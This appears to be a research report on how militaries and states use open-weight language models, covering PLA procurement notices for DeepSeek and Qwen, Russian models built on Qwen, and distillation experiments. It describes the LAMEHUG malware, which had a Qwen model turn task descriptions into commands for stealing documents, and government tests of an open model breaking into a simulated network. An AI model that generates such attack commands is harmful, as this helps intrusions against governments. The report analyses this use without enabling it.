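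Most of the jobs in the August 2025 notice are ordinary work for a language model, but it is less clear what the model would do in flight-path analysis. A flight path is a series of positions and times, which conventional software handles well. The language model might only pass an analyst's question to such software and put the result into words. The request for control of unmanned vehicles is also ambiguous. A "DeepSeek-enabled" system could turn a commander's order into tasks for each vehicle, or it could make decisions while the vehicles move, which would require it to be much faster and more reliable.

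In the later notices, the buyer of the medical system would accept either DeepSeek or Qwen, and the buyer of the command servers wanted to develop software with both. The May request required four Chinese model families to work on the same isolated network. By 2026, then, some military buyers could choose among several domestic models for the same job, and losing any one of them would probably have delayed these buyers only slightly.

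#### One cyber range or two?

McFaul and Bresnick cite one notice for a cyber range (a training environment where personnel practise on computer systems), and the House committees cite another. Both notices name DeepSeek and use the phrases "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", but one dates from March 2025 and the other from 10 July.

The notices could still belong to one project. A military buyer may advertise a project again after bidding fails, but a second unit could also have copied the first one's wording. IANS doesn't name the unit or province behind the July notice, so the question remains open. If there was only one project, the CSET article and the House report describe the same example of a PLA unit seeking DeepSeek for attack training. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the military had used the model.

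### Is "DeepSeek-70B" an American model?

The May 2025 request came from a PLA research laboratory that wanted to run "DeepSeek-70B" and "Qwen-32B". The numbers are roughly how many billions of weights each model has. DeepSeek's main models, V3 and R1, have 671 billion each. The company also released six smaller models alongside R1, and the only one with 70 billion weights is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. DeepSeek made it by training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on answers from R1.

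The laboratory was therefore probably asking to run a modified American model under a Chinese name. People commonly dropped "Llama" from the name. For example, Ollama, a popular program for running models on local computers, lists the same model as "deepseek-r1:70b".

No public source confirms this inference, and McFaul and Bresnick do not say which 70-billion-weight model the laboratory meant. DeepSeek had also released a 67-billion-weight model in 2023, trained from scratch, and a careless buyer might have rounded 67 up to 70. That is less likely, because the 67-billion model was 18 months old by then and much weaker at reasoning. The full technical specification or the winning company's bid would show which model the laboratory meant.

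Sixteen H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each provide 1,280 gigabytes. The 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and the full R1 needs about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits. The laboratory may have wanted the spare capacity for fine-tuning, for several users at once, or for the modelling itself, so the hardware does not clarify its plans further.

If the inference is right, counts of "DeepSeek" notices overstate the military's independence from American open models, since some of the notices may refer to versions of Llama. The laboratory did not necessarily depend on Meta, however. The same request named Qwen-32B, and DeepSeek had also released a 32-billion-weight version of its distilled model built on Qwen, so the laboratory had at least one Chinese alternative, though with fewer than half as many weights.

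### Did DeepSeek analyse 10,000 battles in 48 seconds?

Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed in their own summary that their DeepSeek-powered system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task that would take a team of military planners 48 hours. Reuters reported the claim but could not verify it.

Earlier reports describe a different task. GMT8 Press' *Military simulation major breakthrough!* (2025), citing the university's website, reports that Professor Fu Yanfang's team had automated the generation of scenarios for military simulations. A Global Times headline from the same week, *Chinese university unveils new DeepSeek-based simulated military scenario generator* (2025), also describes scenario generation. A scenario sets out the starting conditions of a simulated battle, such as the terrain, the forces and their missions. Producing 10,000 scenarios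 is much easier than playing out 10,000 battles and working out what a commander should do in each.

The comparison with human planners doesn't make sense either. Forty-eight hours is 172,800 seconds, so a team that assessed 10,000 scenarios in that time would spend about 17 seconds on each. GMT8 Press's wording suggests a more plausible reading, in which a commander takes 48 hours to prepare a scenario by hand and the system then produces 10,000 variations in 48 seconds.

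That is about 208 variations a second. If DeepSeek wrote every one in full, at only 100 tokens each, it would have to produce nearly 21,000 tokens a second, about 80 times the speed that FitzGerald and colleagues measured for the much smaller gpt-oss-20b on one graphics card. A large group of servers could manage it. With less computation, the language model could write one template and an ordinary program could vary the numbers, but then DeepSeek would contribute little to the speed. The university's figures also don't cover how realistic the scenarios were, or whether the 10,000 differed in ways that would matter to a planner.

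A second widely reported example is the P60, a military vehicle that NORINCO unveiled in February 2025. Reuters described it as "powered by" DeepSeek and able to carry out combat-support operations autonomously at 50 kilometres an hour. DeepSeek had released R1 only weeks earlier and V3 less than two months before February. That left NORINCO little time to make either model central to how the vehicle drives, so the model more likely serves an added function, such as interpreting instructions. NORINCO did not answer Reuters' questions about its use of AI.

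### What military authors doubt

Chinese military researchers have published their own criticisms of these models, sometimes from the same institutions that recommend them.

According to Cheung and Lau, experts at the PLA Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy consider R1 too large for small autonomous platforms in the field and think the "more compact" V3 is better suited, although it reasons less deeply. But V3 and R1 are the same size, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further. Even at 4 bits per weight, either would take up about 335 gigabytes, far too much for a small drone.

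Another study that Cheung and Lau cite argues that DeepSeek can run on drones because it is about one-eighth the size of GPT-4. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, so outsiders cannot check the comparison. The claim about drones makes sense only for the small distilled models, which start at 1.5 billion weights. DeepSeek's models differ in size by a factor of more than 400, so a notice that gives only the company's name does not specify which one the buyer wants.

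The doubts about reliability are more serious. The artillery academy's experts warn that V3 sometimes produces unstable or high-risk tactical outputs, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Defence research institutes report from their evaluations that response times fluctuate and that results are hard to reproduce when the network is under stress. They also note that the tests used too few cases to support firm statistical conclusions. An army has good reason to keep the model away from urgent decisions if it can't predict when an answer will arrive or whether the same question will get the same answer.

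Some of these concerns predate DeepSeek. Haver reports that in February 2024 researchers at the Academy of Military Science warned that the limited intelligence of ChatGPT-like systems could have catastrophic consequences in command and control. An August 2024 article in PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper, compared large models to encyclopedias. It said they could draw only on their training data, so they would need current intelligence to judge a battlefield. Developers can provide some of that by adding recent reports to the model's input, but the quality of the answers will then be limited by the quality of the reports.

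Other authors fear that openly available components could expose code, leak data or let an enemy manipulate the system. According to Cheung and Lau, NUDT researchers propose federated verification, watermark tracing and multifactor authentication as safeguards. Authentication limits who can use a system and watermarks can help trace a leak, but neither would stop an authorised user from receiving a bad answer.

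Secrecy also led one unit to choose a Chinese model that it could run itself. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, describes a 2025 paper from PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents for the report. The unit's researchers judged third-party models unsuitable for classified information, so they trained a domestic model to run entirely within military networks. Part of its training data came from GPT-3.5, a closed American model, which they had used to write summaries of software code.

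Many PLA authors remain enthusiastic about DeepSeek. An NUDT paper claims that its design cuts training energy use by about 40% compared with GPT-4-class models, without loss of accuracy. Even if that is right, most of the saving goes to DeepSeek, which does the training. Cheung and Lau conclude that backers and sceptics are still debating how useful the model is, and that official support depends on whether the PLA's own tests confirm its benefits.

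### Military visitors at Zhipu

A PLA unit could run DeepSeek or Qwen models on servers in China without paying the developer or signing a contract with it, so a notice that names either model is not evidence that the developer helped the military. Airbnb, for example, told the House committees that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States and has neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed a contract with one.

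The House committees make a more direct allegation about Zhipu, the developer of GLM. According to IANS, they reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees believe the bureau handles signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. In American intelligence reports, that phrase normally means that a judgement is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated enough for high confidence.

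The committees did not say what the visitors discussed. The visitors may have come to buy a product, ask for technical help, inspect the company or arrange early access to a new model. Only some of these would give the bureau anything it could not download. The evidence is also hard for outsiders to assess because the report, which has a classified annex, draws partly on classified briefings, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

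Help from Zhipu could be valuable to such a unit. The House Homeland Security Committee says the US National Institute of Standards and Technology identified a recent Zhipu model as the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber operations. Zhipu's engineers could adapt the model to the bureau's needs faster than outsiders could, though no public evidence shows that they have done so.

A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters in October 2025 that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The published statement included no supporting evidence, and DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

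### From request to use

A notice is an early step in a purchase. The buyer still has to choose a supplier, the supplier has to deliver a working system, and the unit has to use it. Public evidence becomes scarcer at each step.

There is some evidence that suppliers won contracts. Cheung and Lau found that private companies had won most of the PLA contracts for DeepSeek-integrated tools, ahead of state-owned firms, which they suggest are slower to adapt. Open weights probably helped, because a company can bid without owning a leading model. One of the biggest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, whose machines mainly use Huawei processors. Its defence contracts are worth tens of millions of renminbi (several million dollars), all for AI hardware. They are evidence that the military bought computers that could run DeepSeek, but it is unclear what the military runs on them.

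Haver's search of the procurement records suggests how little they reveal. Among hundreds of references to generative AI, she identified only three likely attempts to acquire it for intelligence work, and another 15 that were plausible but too vague to confirm. In November 2024, in one of the three, a likely PLA entity requested a system that monitors online data for early signs of infectious disease, and the bidding results appeared a month later. She reports no winner for the other two requests.

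The best public evidence of delivery comes from a seller, the Chinese data company TRS. It said in its 2024 annual report that it had adopted a DeepSeek model as the base for its product line. The line includes a model for open-source intelligence, whose listed customers include NUDT, the PLA National Defense University and "multiple defense departments". An annual report deserves more trust than a promotional video, but TRS still had reason to present its business favourably. It did not report how often these customers used the product, or for what.

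There is even less evidence of use. A senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, part of the defence company AVIC, said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek and praised its potential for aeronautical research. He had worked on two of China's carrier-based fighters, but his account doesn't show that troops use the model. The police applications that Cheung and Lau describe are mostly pilot projects, and officers use DeepSeek mainly for basic tasks such as drafting documents. None of these accounts measures an effect on military performance, such as faster planning or fewer mistakes in intelligence reports.

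McFaul and Bresnick go further than their evidence when they write that the PLA "is deploying" Chinese commercial models. Their examples are procurement requests, and they acknowledge elsewhere that such documents don't support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted. The military also has reason to keep its most sensitive purchases off a public website, so office work, medical records and training may make up a larger share of the public notices than of its actual AI work.

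A fuller count would help show whether a few vivid examples reflect a general trend. CSET has built a dataset of thousands of PLA procurement documents, which its *Letter from the Director* describes as the basis for a series of papers. In April 2026 McFaul and Bresnick promised a study of the language-model purchases, but it was not among the newest reports listed on CSET's website in early October. CSET's broader report from February 2026, *China's Military AI Wish List*, covers only notices from 2023 and 2024, before the PLA's rush to DeepSeek.

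## Have Russia, Iran or North Korea built on open models?

The Russian bank T-Bank and the Russian search company Yandex both acknowledge that they made language models by continuing the training of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family. These are commercial products, so they don't show that the Russian army uses Qwen. More direct evidence of Russian state use comes from a piece of malware from July 2025 that sent requests to a Qwen model. Ukraine linked it, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that Russian military intelligence is thought to run. It remains unclear whether Iran or North Korea has built on open models.

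### Which Russian models began as Qwen?

T-Bank has published the most detail. It built its first large model, T-pro 1.0, on Qwen 2.5. The model card, *T-pro-it-1.0*, describes a first stage of further pretraining on 100 billion tokens of Russian text mixed with some English. The bank's engineers started the next version from Qwen3-32B, and the Gen-T Team's *T-pro 2.0* (2025) explains what they changed.

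T-Bank's team began with the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces, or tokens, that a model reads. Qwen's tokenizer cuts Russian words into many small pieces, which makes Russian slower and more expensive to process than English. The team replaced 34,000 rarely used tokens in the vocabulary with Cyrillic ones. On Wikipedia articles in eight languages that use Cyrillic, the average fell from 3.63 tokens per word to 2.71, about a quarter fewer. The team then trained the model on 40 billion tokens of instructions and answers, roughly half of them in Russian. A much larger Qwen model, also made by Alibaba, had rewritten all the answers. Alibaba had pretrained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, 900 times as many as T-Bank used in this stage.

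The team's own tests suggest that nearly all of T-pro 2.0's reasoning ability came from Alibaba's base model, and that T-Bank's training improved its Russian. On eight sets of mathematics, science and programming problems in Russian, T-pro 2.0 averaged 0.662 and the unmodified Qwen3-32B averaged 0.660, and each scored higher on four. On MERA, a Russian test of general knowledge and language, T-Bank's training raised the score from 0.58 to 0.66. T-pro also did better in conversations judged by a DeepSeek model. The bank kept the same base for *T-pro-it-2.1*.

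Yandex built on Qwen models even though it could already pretrain its own. It trained YandexGPT 5 Pro starting from the weights of Qwen-2.5-32B-base, according to company documentation that bne IntelliNews quotes in *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). A later model, Alice AI LLM, started from the weights of Qwen3-235B. Yandex says that training this way took "an order of magnitude less time" than starting from random weights. *T-pro 2.0* notes that Yandex pretrained the smaller YandexGPT 5 Lite itself, so the company evidently used Qwen to get a large model sooner rather than because it lacked the expertise to make one.

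In September 2026 Yandex announced Alice AI Foundation, which it says it trained from scratch without foreign components. The model has 80 billion weights, 3 billion of them active at a time, and Yandex trained it on 18 trillion tokens, according to RT's *«Яндекс» создал суверенную языковую модель Alice AI Foundation* (2026), a Russian state media report that relays the business daily Vedomosti. Yandex published the weights, so outsiders can look for traces of a foreign base model.

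A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as

6 × active weights × training tokens.

Qwen3-235B has 22 billion active weights. By this rule, Alibaba used about 15 times as much computation to train the base that Yandex borrowed as Yandex used to train its own. The estimate ignores improvements in method, and Yandex may have chosen a small network because it is cheap to run. But it gives an idea of how much expensive training Yandex got for free by downloading the base.

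### Did Sber train GigaChat from scratch?

At least one of them probably has. Sber (also known as Sberbank), Russia's state-controlled bank, describes its own pretraining in *GigaChat Family* (2025). Sber says it also trained the later GigaChat 3 Ultra from scratch on its own collection of text, with a design inspired by DeepSeek V3.

The Moscow Times (2025), by contrast, wrote that DeepSeek's code "forms the basis" for GigaChat MAX. The two accounts are compatible if "code" means only the layout of the network. The later GigaChat 3 Ultra has about 702 billion weights and DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion, so GigaChat 3 Ultra is not a simple copy, though it could be an enlarged one. Better support comes from the exile newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe, which, according to bne IntelliNews, tested five Russian model families and concluded that all except GigaChat were built on Qwen.

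| Model | Developer | Starting weights | Who reported the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-pro 1.0 | T-Bank | Qwen 2.5 | T-Bank |
| T-pro 2.0 and 2.1 | T-Bank | Qwen3-32B | T-Bank |
| YandexGPT 5 Pro | Yandex | Qwen-2.5-32B | Yandex |
| YandexGPT 5 Lite | Yandex | None (trained from scratch) | T-Bank's engineers |
| Alice AI LLM | Yandex | Qwen3-235B | Yandex |
| Alice AI Foundation | Yandex | None (trained from scratch) | Yandex |
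| Cotype | MTS, a mobile operator | Qwen-2.5-32B | Novaya Gazeta Europe |
| BerryLM | Wildberries, an online retailer | Qwen | Novaya Gazeta Europe |
| GigaChat | Sber | None (trained from scratch) | Sber; Novaya Gazeta Europe's tests agree |

Starting from Qwen did not automatically put a company ahead of Sber. On eight reasoning tests run by T-Bank, the Qwen-based YandexGPT 5 Pro averaged 0.27 and Sber's GigaChat 2 Max averaged 0.30, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o. T-Bank's own T-pro 2.0 did more than twice as well, but it is a reasoning model and the other three are not. Its large gain therefore seems to have come from building on Qwen3, which already had a reasoning mode, and not simply from using an open model. T-Bank competes with Yandex and Sber, so the exact margins deserve some caution.

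Sber has since published weights that other Russian organisations can use instead of Qwen. The company told IT Brief UK that any firm in Russia can run them inside its own secure network and fine-tune them on sensitive data. Sber's models perform somewhat worse than the Chinese ones. *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, Sber's own comparison, reports scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, of 85.3 for Sber's base model and 88.7 for a DeepSeek base model with a third fewer weights.

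### What the Russian state wants to use

In July 2026 Russia's parliament passed a law that creates two categories of large AI model. A Russian developer must produce every component of a "sovereign" model. A "national" model may contain foreign components if they have an open licence, as the law firm Lidings explains in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*. Another firm, Denuo, considers this exception important because Russian businesses often build on Qwen and DeepSeek. The government can reserve certain uses for the two categories, according to Meduza's *Russia's State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026).

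In June, before Yandex announced Alice AI Foundation, an industry source said that Sber's model would count as sovereign and Yandex's as national (Meduza, *Russia revises AI regulation bill*, 2026). In November, Russia's digital minister was reported to expect to register at least two sovereign models and several national ones in spring 2027 (Церковный, *Шадаев*, 2026). The minister wants such systems to have priority in government, health care, education and critical infrastructure.

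If the armed forces follow the same policy, they could use either GigaChat or a Qwen-based model that qualifies as national for secret work. The law doesn't show which, if either, they have chosen. T-Bank released T-pro 2.0 under a licence that lets anyone use it, including a military unit.

Commercial demand for foreign models is easier to measure. In the first half of 2026, Yandex's own models processed 54% of the tokens on its AI cloud platform, Alibaba's Qwen 21.2%, DeepSeek 13.5% and OpenAI's gpt-oss 7.5%, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). These figures understate Alibaba's role, because some of Yandex's "own" models began as Qwen. OpenAI doesn't offer its own service in Russia, but it published the weights of both gpt-oss models, so Yandex can provide them and lists them in its *Common instance models*.

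### Ukraine's malware finding

On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, learned of emails to government bodies that posed as messages from a ministry official and carried malware, which it named LAMEHUG. The malware collected documents and basic information about the infected computer. It used a language model, Qwen 2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, to turn written descriptions of these tasks into commands, and reached the model through the online service of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models. An English text of the alert appears in the AI Incident Database's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025).

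CERT-UA linked the activity with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group. SSSCIP, the agency that oversees CERT-UA, described the group as "controlled by Russian special services" in *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025). Resilience Media ties it more specifically to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. CERT-UA didn't publish its reasons for the attribution, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025). The choice of model doesn't support the attribution, since criminals and hobbyists can use Qwen as easily as a state can.

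Even if the attribution is right, LAMEHUG is a weak example of a state building on open weights. Nobody is reported to have fine-tuned the model, and the malware depended on servers run by someone else, who could have blocked its requests. A closed model with a similar interface might have done the same job if its provider hadn't noticed. The written descriptions were also fixed in advance, so the attackers could have prepared ordinary commands themselves. The case shows that people attacking a government were willing to rely on an open Chinese model during an operation, which is more than the Chinese procurement notices establish, but it doesn't show that Qwen made the attack more successful.

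### Iran and North Korea

OpenAI and Google have reported that hackers linked to Iran and North Korea used ChatGPT and Gemini. Both are closed services, so these reports are not evidence that either state has built on an open model. The companies detected the hackers because they could monitor their users' accounts. Nobody can monitor a downloaded model on a private network in the same way, so a hacking group that switched from ChatGPT to such a model would no longer appear in the companies' reports.

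Attacks by criminals or unidentified groups also don't establish that a state has a national program. If a criminal in Tehran runs Qwen on a rented server, that doesn't mean the Iranian army uses it. Better evidence would be a military paper that names its base model, a purchase record, or published weights that outsiders could compare with Qwen's. The Russian cases can't substitute for such evidence, because Russia has large technology companies that train models and publish papers about them.

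### Do weaker programs gain more?

There is a good argument that losing access to open models would set these states back more than China. Commey's model implies that a builder with fewer ways to replace a model takes longer to replace it. A PLA laboratory that lost access to Llama in 2024 could have turned to several Chinese models. A state with few laboratories and little computing power may have to train its own or go without.

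Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, and that training the most advanced models becomes two to three and a half times as expensive every year. At those rates, a budget that covers a leading model's training run today would cover only between an eighth and about a fortieth of one in three years. Russian companies' combined budget for AI hardware is $1.5–2.5 billion, according to bne IntelliNews, compared with at least $635 billion of planned capital spending in 2026 by four American companies. Russia's grey-market imports of restricted AI servers have reportedly fallen from thousands in 2024 to dozens in 2026.

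Dozens of servers are far too few to pretrain a leading model, but they are enough to run one. Kimi K3's weights, at 4 bits each, would fit in the memory of three servers with eight 80-gigabyte chips each. British and American government testers, whose results Woodward and Rogoyski summarise, asked the model to break into a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Even the weaker result is a large step up for a state that couldn't have trained a similar model. Sputnik's *报告：俄罗斯企业对中国人工智能模型的兴趣日益增长* (2026) likewise attributes the appeal of Chinese open weights in Russia to the country's shortage of computing power. Sputnik is Russian state media, and its report covers a study from the Valdai Club, a Moscow discussion forum.

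However, a poor state is also slower to put a new model to use, because it has fewer engineers and can serve fewer users at once. Russia's own models reduce the gain further. A ministry could summarise documents with GigaChat instead of Qwen, so for that job Qwen adds only the difference in quality between the two. That difference is probably much larger for difficult programming or planning. A program can also save more months than China's does and still be far less capable, so the time saved is a poor measure of the threat.

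Russia, at least, now depends mainly on Chinese releases. If an American company withheld its next model, Yandex and T-Bank would still have Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba could deny them its next version by keeping the weights closed, but the Chinese government could still arrange access for Russia by contract, an option the PLA never had with Meta.

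## What does the open base contribute to a distilled reasoning model?

T-Bank's tests suggest that its Russian model owes nearly all its reasoning ability to its Qwen base. Distilled models are harder to judge because their teacher also contributes. DeepSeek released six of them alongside R1, including the Llama-based one that a PLA laboratory probably meant by "DeepSeek-70B". DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives enough detail to estimate roughly what the teacher and the base each contributed.

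### From V3-Base to R1

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, the version of V3 that had only been through pretraining, on 14.8 trillion tokens. It first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers, and a program rewarded those that were correct and followed the required format. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others to the same problem. If answer i has reward rᵢ, its advantage is

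Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s,

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. Then m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

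If all 16 answers are wrong, they earn the same reward, and the model can't learn from them which attempt was better. This kind of training therefore needs a base that already solves hard problems occasionally, as V3-Base did. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school competition, R1-Zero rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9%. DeepSeek had shown it no worked solutions, but its answers grew longer and began to include checks and fresh attempts. The company thinks V3-Base could produce plausible attempts because its pretraining data contained so much mathematics and code.

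R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained R1 in five steps:

1. It fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of readable solutions. R1-Zero had written the originals, and V3 and human annotators had cleaned them up.
2. It applied reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It had the resulting model write several solutions to each of many problems and kept the correct, readable ones, about 600,000 in all. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, some of them from V3's own training data.
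4. It fine-tuned V3-Base on the combined set of 804,745 examples.
5. It finished with another round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller open models on the set from step 3, making two or three passes through the data. Four were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and two were Llama models with 8 and 70 billion. The largest started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. The others started from models that had only been pretrained. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on these six models, although it thought this could improve them substantially.

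The examples average 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion in total. V3-Base was pretrained on roughly 3,400 times as many. A network with random weights could not have learned language, mathematics and science from so little text, so the students must have had most of that knowledge before distillation.

### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could reach the same level without a teacher. To make this model, Qwen2.5-32B-Zero, it trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science for over 10,000 steps. The model produced 512 answers per step, or more than 5 million in total.

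The table adds scores for the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the starting model for *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025). MATH-500 contains 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond contains 198 advanced science questions on which experts with doctorates scored 69.7%. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Reasoning training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None of the training above | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
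| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero (control) | Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Distillation | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| R1 | All five steps | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

The control and the distilled Qwen began with the same weights, so the gap between their scores measures how much better the teacher's examples worked than the model's own trial and error. The gap was 25.6 points on AIME, 2.7 on MATH-500 and 7.1 on GPQA. The control achieved 44% of the distilled model's gain over the ordinary Qwen on AIME, 74% on MATH-500 and 46% on GPQA. By this estimate, the teacher accounted for a little over half of the gain on AIME and GPQA, the two harder tests.

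These shares are rough. Muennighoff's team normally gave each model one attempt at a problem, whereas DeepSeek averaged 64 attempts on AIME and GPQA. A better reinforcement-learning recipe might also have raised the control's score. The ordinary Qwen had been through instruction tuning, unlike the base that DeepSeek used, but it is still a sensible baseline because a raw base can fail a test just by not answering in the expected form. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026), a study of all six students, uses instruction-tuned models for this reason.

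Qwen2.5's pretraining data might already have included reasoning examples from other models, which would inflate the control's scores. DeepSeek therefore repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version. On the 2025 problems, which didn't exist when Alibaba trained the model, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. So a small open base could learn some reasoning without a teacher model.

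A teacher model helps most when the student model can't learn from trial and error. If the student fails a problem on all 16 attempts, GRPO has no correct answer to reward, but the student can still imitate a complete solution from the teacher. The teacher must already be able to solve the problem, and DeepSeek trained its teacher from V3-Base.

The distilled models were by-products of that work. R1 contains no Qwen or Llama weights, and DeepSeek could have released it without them. But DeepSeek did use an open model while developing R1. Its early trials of reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights failed, and it saw large gains only after moving to bigger models, including Qwen's 32-billion-weight model. According to the report, promising results from a model of about 30 billion weights, probably the same one, also gave the team confidence to scale up. An open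 Chinese base therefore seems to have given DeepSeek an inexpensive way to test methods for R1.

### The same examples on seven bases

The control held the base fixed. DeepSeek's other results come from seven different bases trained on the same 804,745 examples. The seventh was V3-Base itself, as it stood after step 4 and before the final reinforcement learning.

| Base | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
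|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 78.1 | 95.4 | 71.2 |

Base models trained on the same examples scored between 28.9% and 78.1% on AIME. The strongest, V3-Base, nearly matched the finished R1, so the gap between R1 and the models distilled from it came mostly from their bases, not from the last round of training. V3-Base had an advantage, though, because the model that generated the examples was itself built from V3-Base.

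After training on 800,000 good examples, a Chinese and an American base performed about equally, and the base's size mattered more than its country of origin. Llama-3.1-8B trailed the slightly smaller Qwen model by 5 points on AIME, but Alibaba had specialised that Qwen model in mathematics, and the two tied on science. Among the larger distilled models, Qwen led Llama on AIME by less than one problem out of 30. Llama led on GPQA by about six questions out of 198, perhaps because a model with twice as many weights can store more facts.

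### Why did the same training help Qwen more than Llama?

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B to play Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models began with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of identical training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

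Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen checked its results, abandoned approaches that weren't working, set subgoals and reasoned backwards from the target more often than Llama did. Even a Llama model with 70 billion weights rarely abandoned a failing approach. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the habits that appear in successful answers, so it had less to strengthen in Llama.

To test whether the habits caused the difference, the team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed them, and fine-tuned Llama on these before the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen. Solutions with the habits but wrong answers worked equally well. Fine-tuning on placeholder text of the same length left Llama at 30–35%, so longer answers alone didn't explain the gain. Continuing Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text, rewritten to bring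 out the habits, also closed the gap.

Llama's disadvantage was therefore real but easy to fix, at least for one kind of puzzle and at this model size. The fix required another model to write the examples, Claude in one experiment and Qwen-2.5-32B in the other. This fits DeepSeek's results, because its teacher model's solutions were full of checking and backtracking, which would have given the Llama students the behaviors they lacked.

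#### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards given at random rather than for correct answers. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were accurate. Llama and OLMo 2, an American model with public training data, improved little or got worse with random rewards.

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the ability behind the improvement must already have been in Qwen. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping, GRPO's limit on how far a single update can change the model, has the side effect of strengthening whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tended to reason in computer code, and its answers were more often correct when it did.

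*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests instead that Qwen had already seen the test. A later review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, shown the first 60% of a problem's text, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with only 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a clean set of problems, only accurate rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that the random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

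The starting score may also have been too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes much of the apparent gain to the model adapting to the test's prompt format. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team itself reported that a meaningless prompt improved Qwen's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu included *Spurious Rewards* in a critique of papers whose starting scores differ from official or standardised ones.

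Memorised answers may not explain all of the gains from random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* also describes work that found such gains in some non-Qwen models and attributed them to the strength of the model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) says its training problems were probably absent from Qwen2.5-Math's data, but that is weak evidence about whether Qwen had seen the test problems. The review considers the dispute unresolved.

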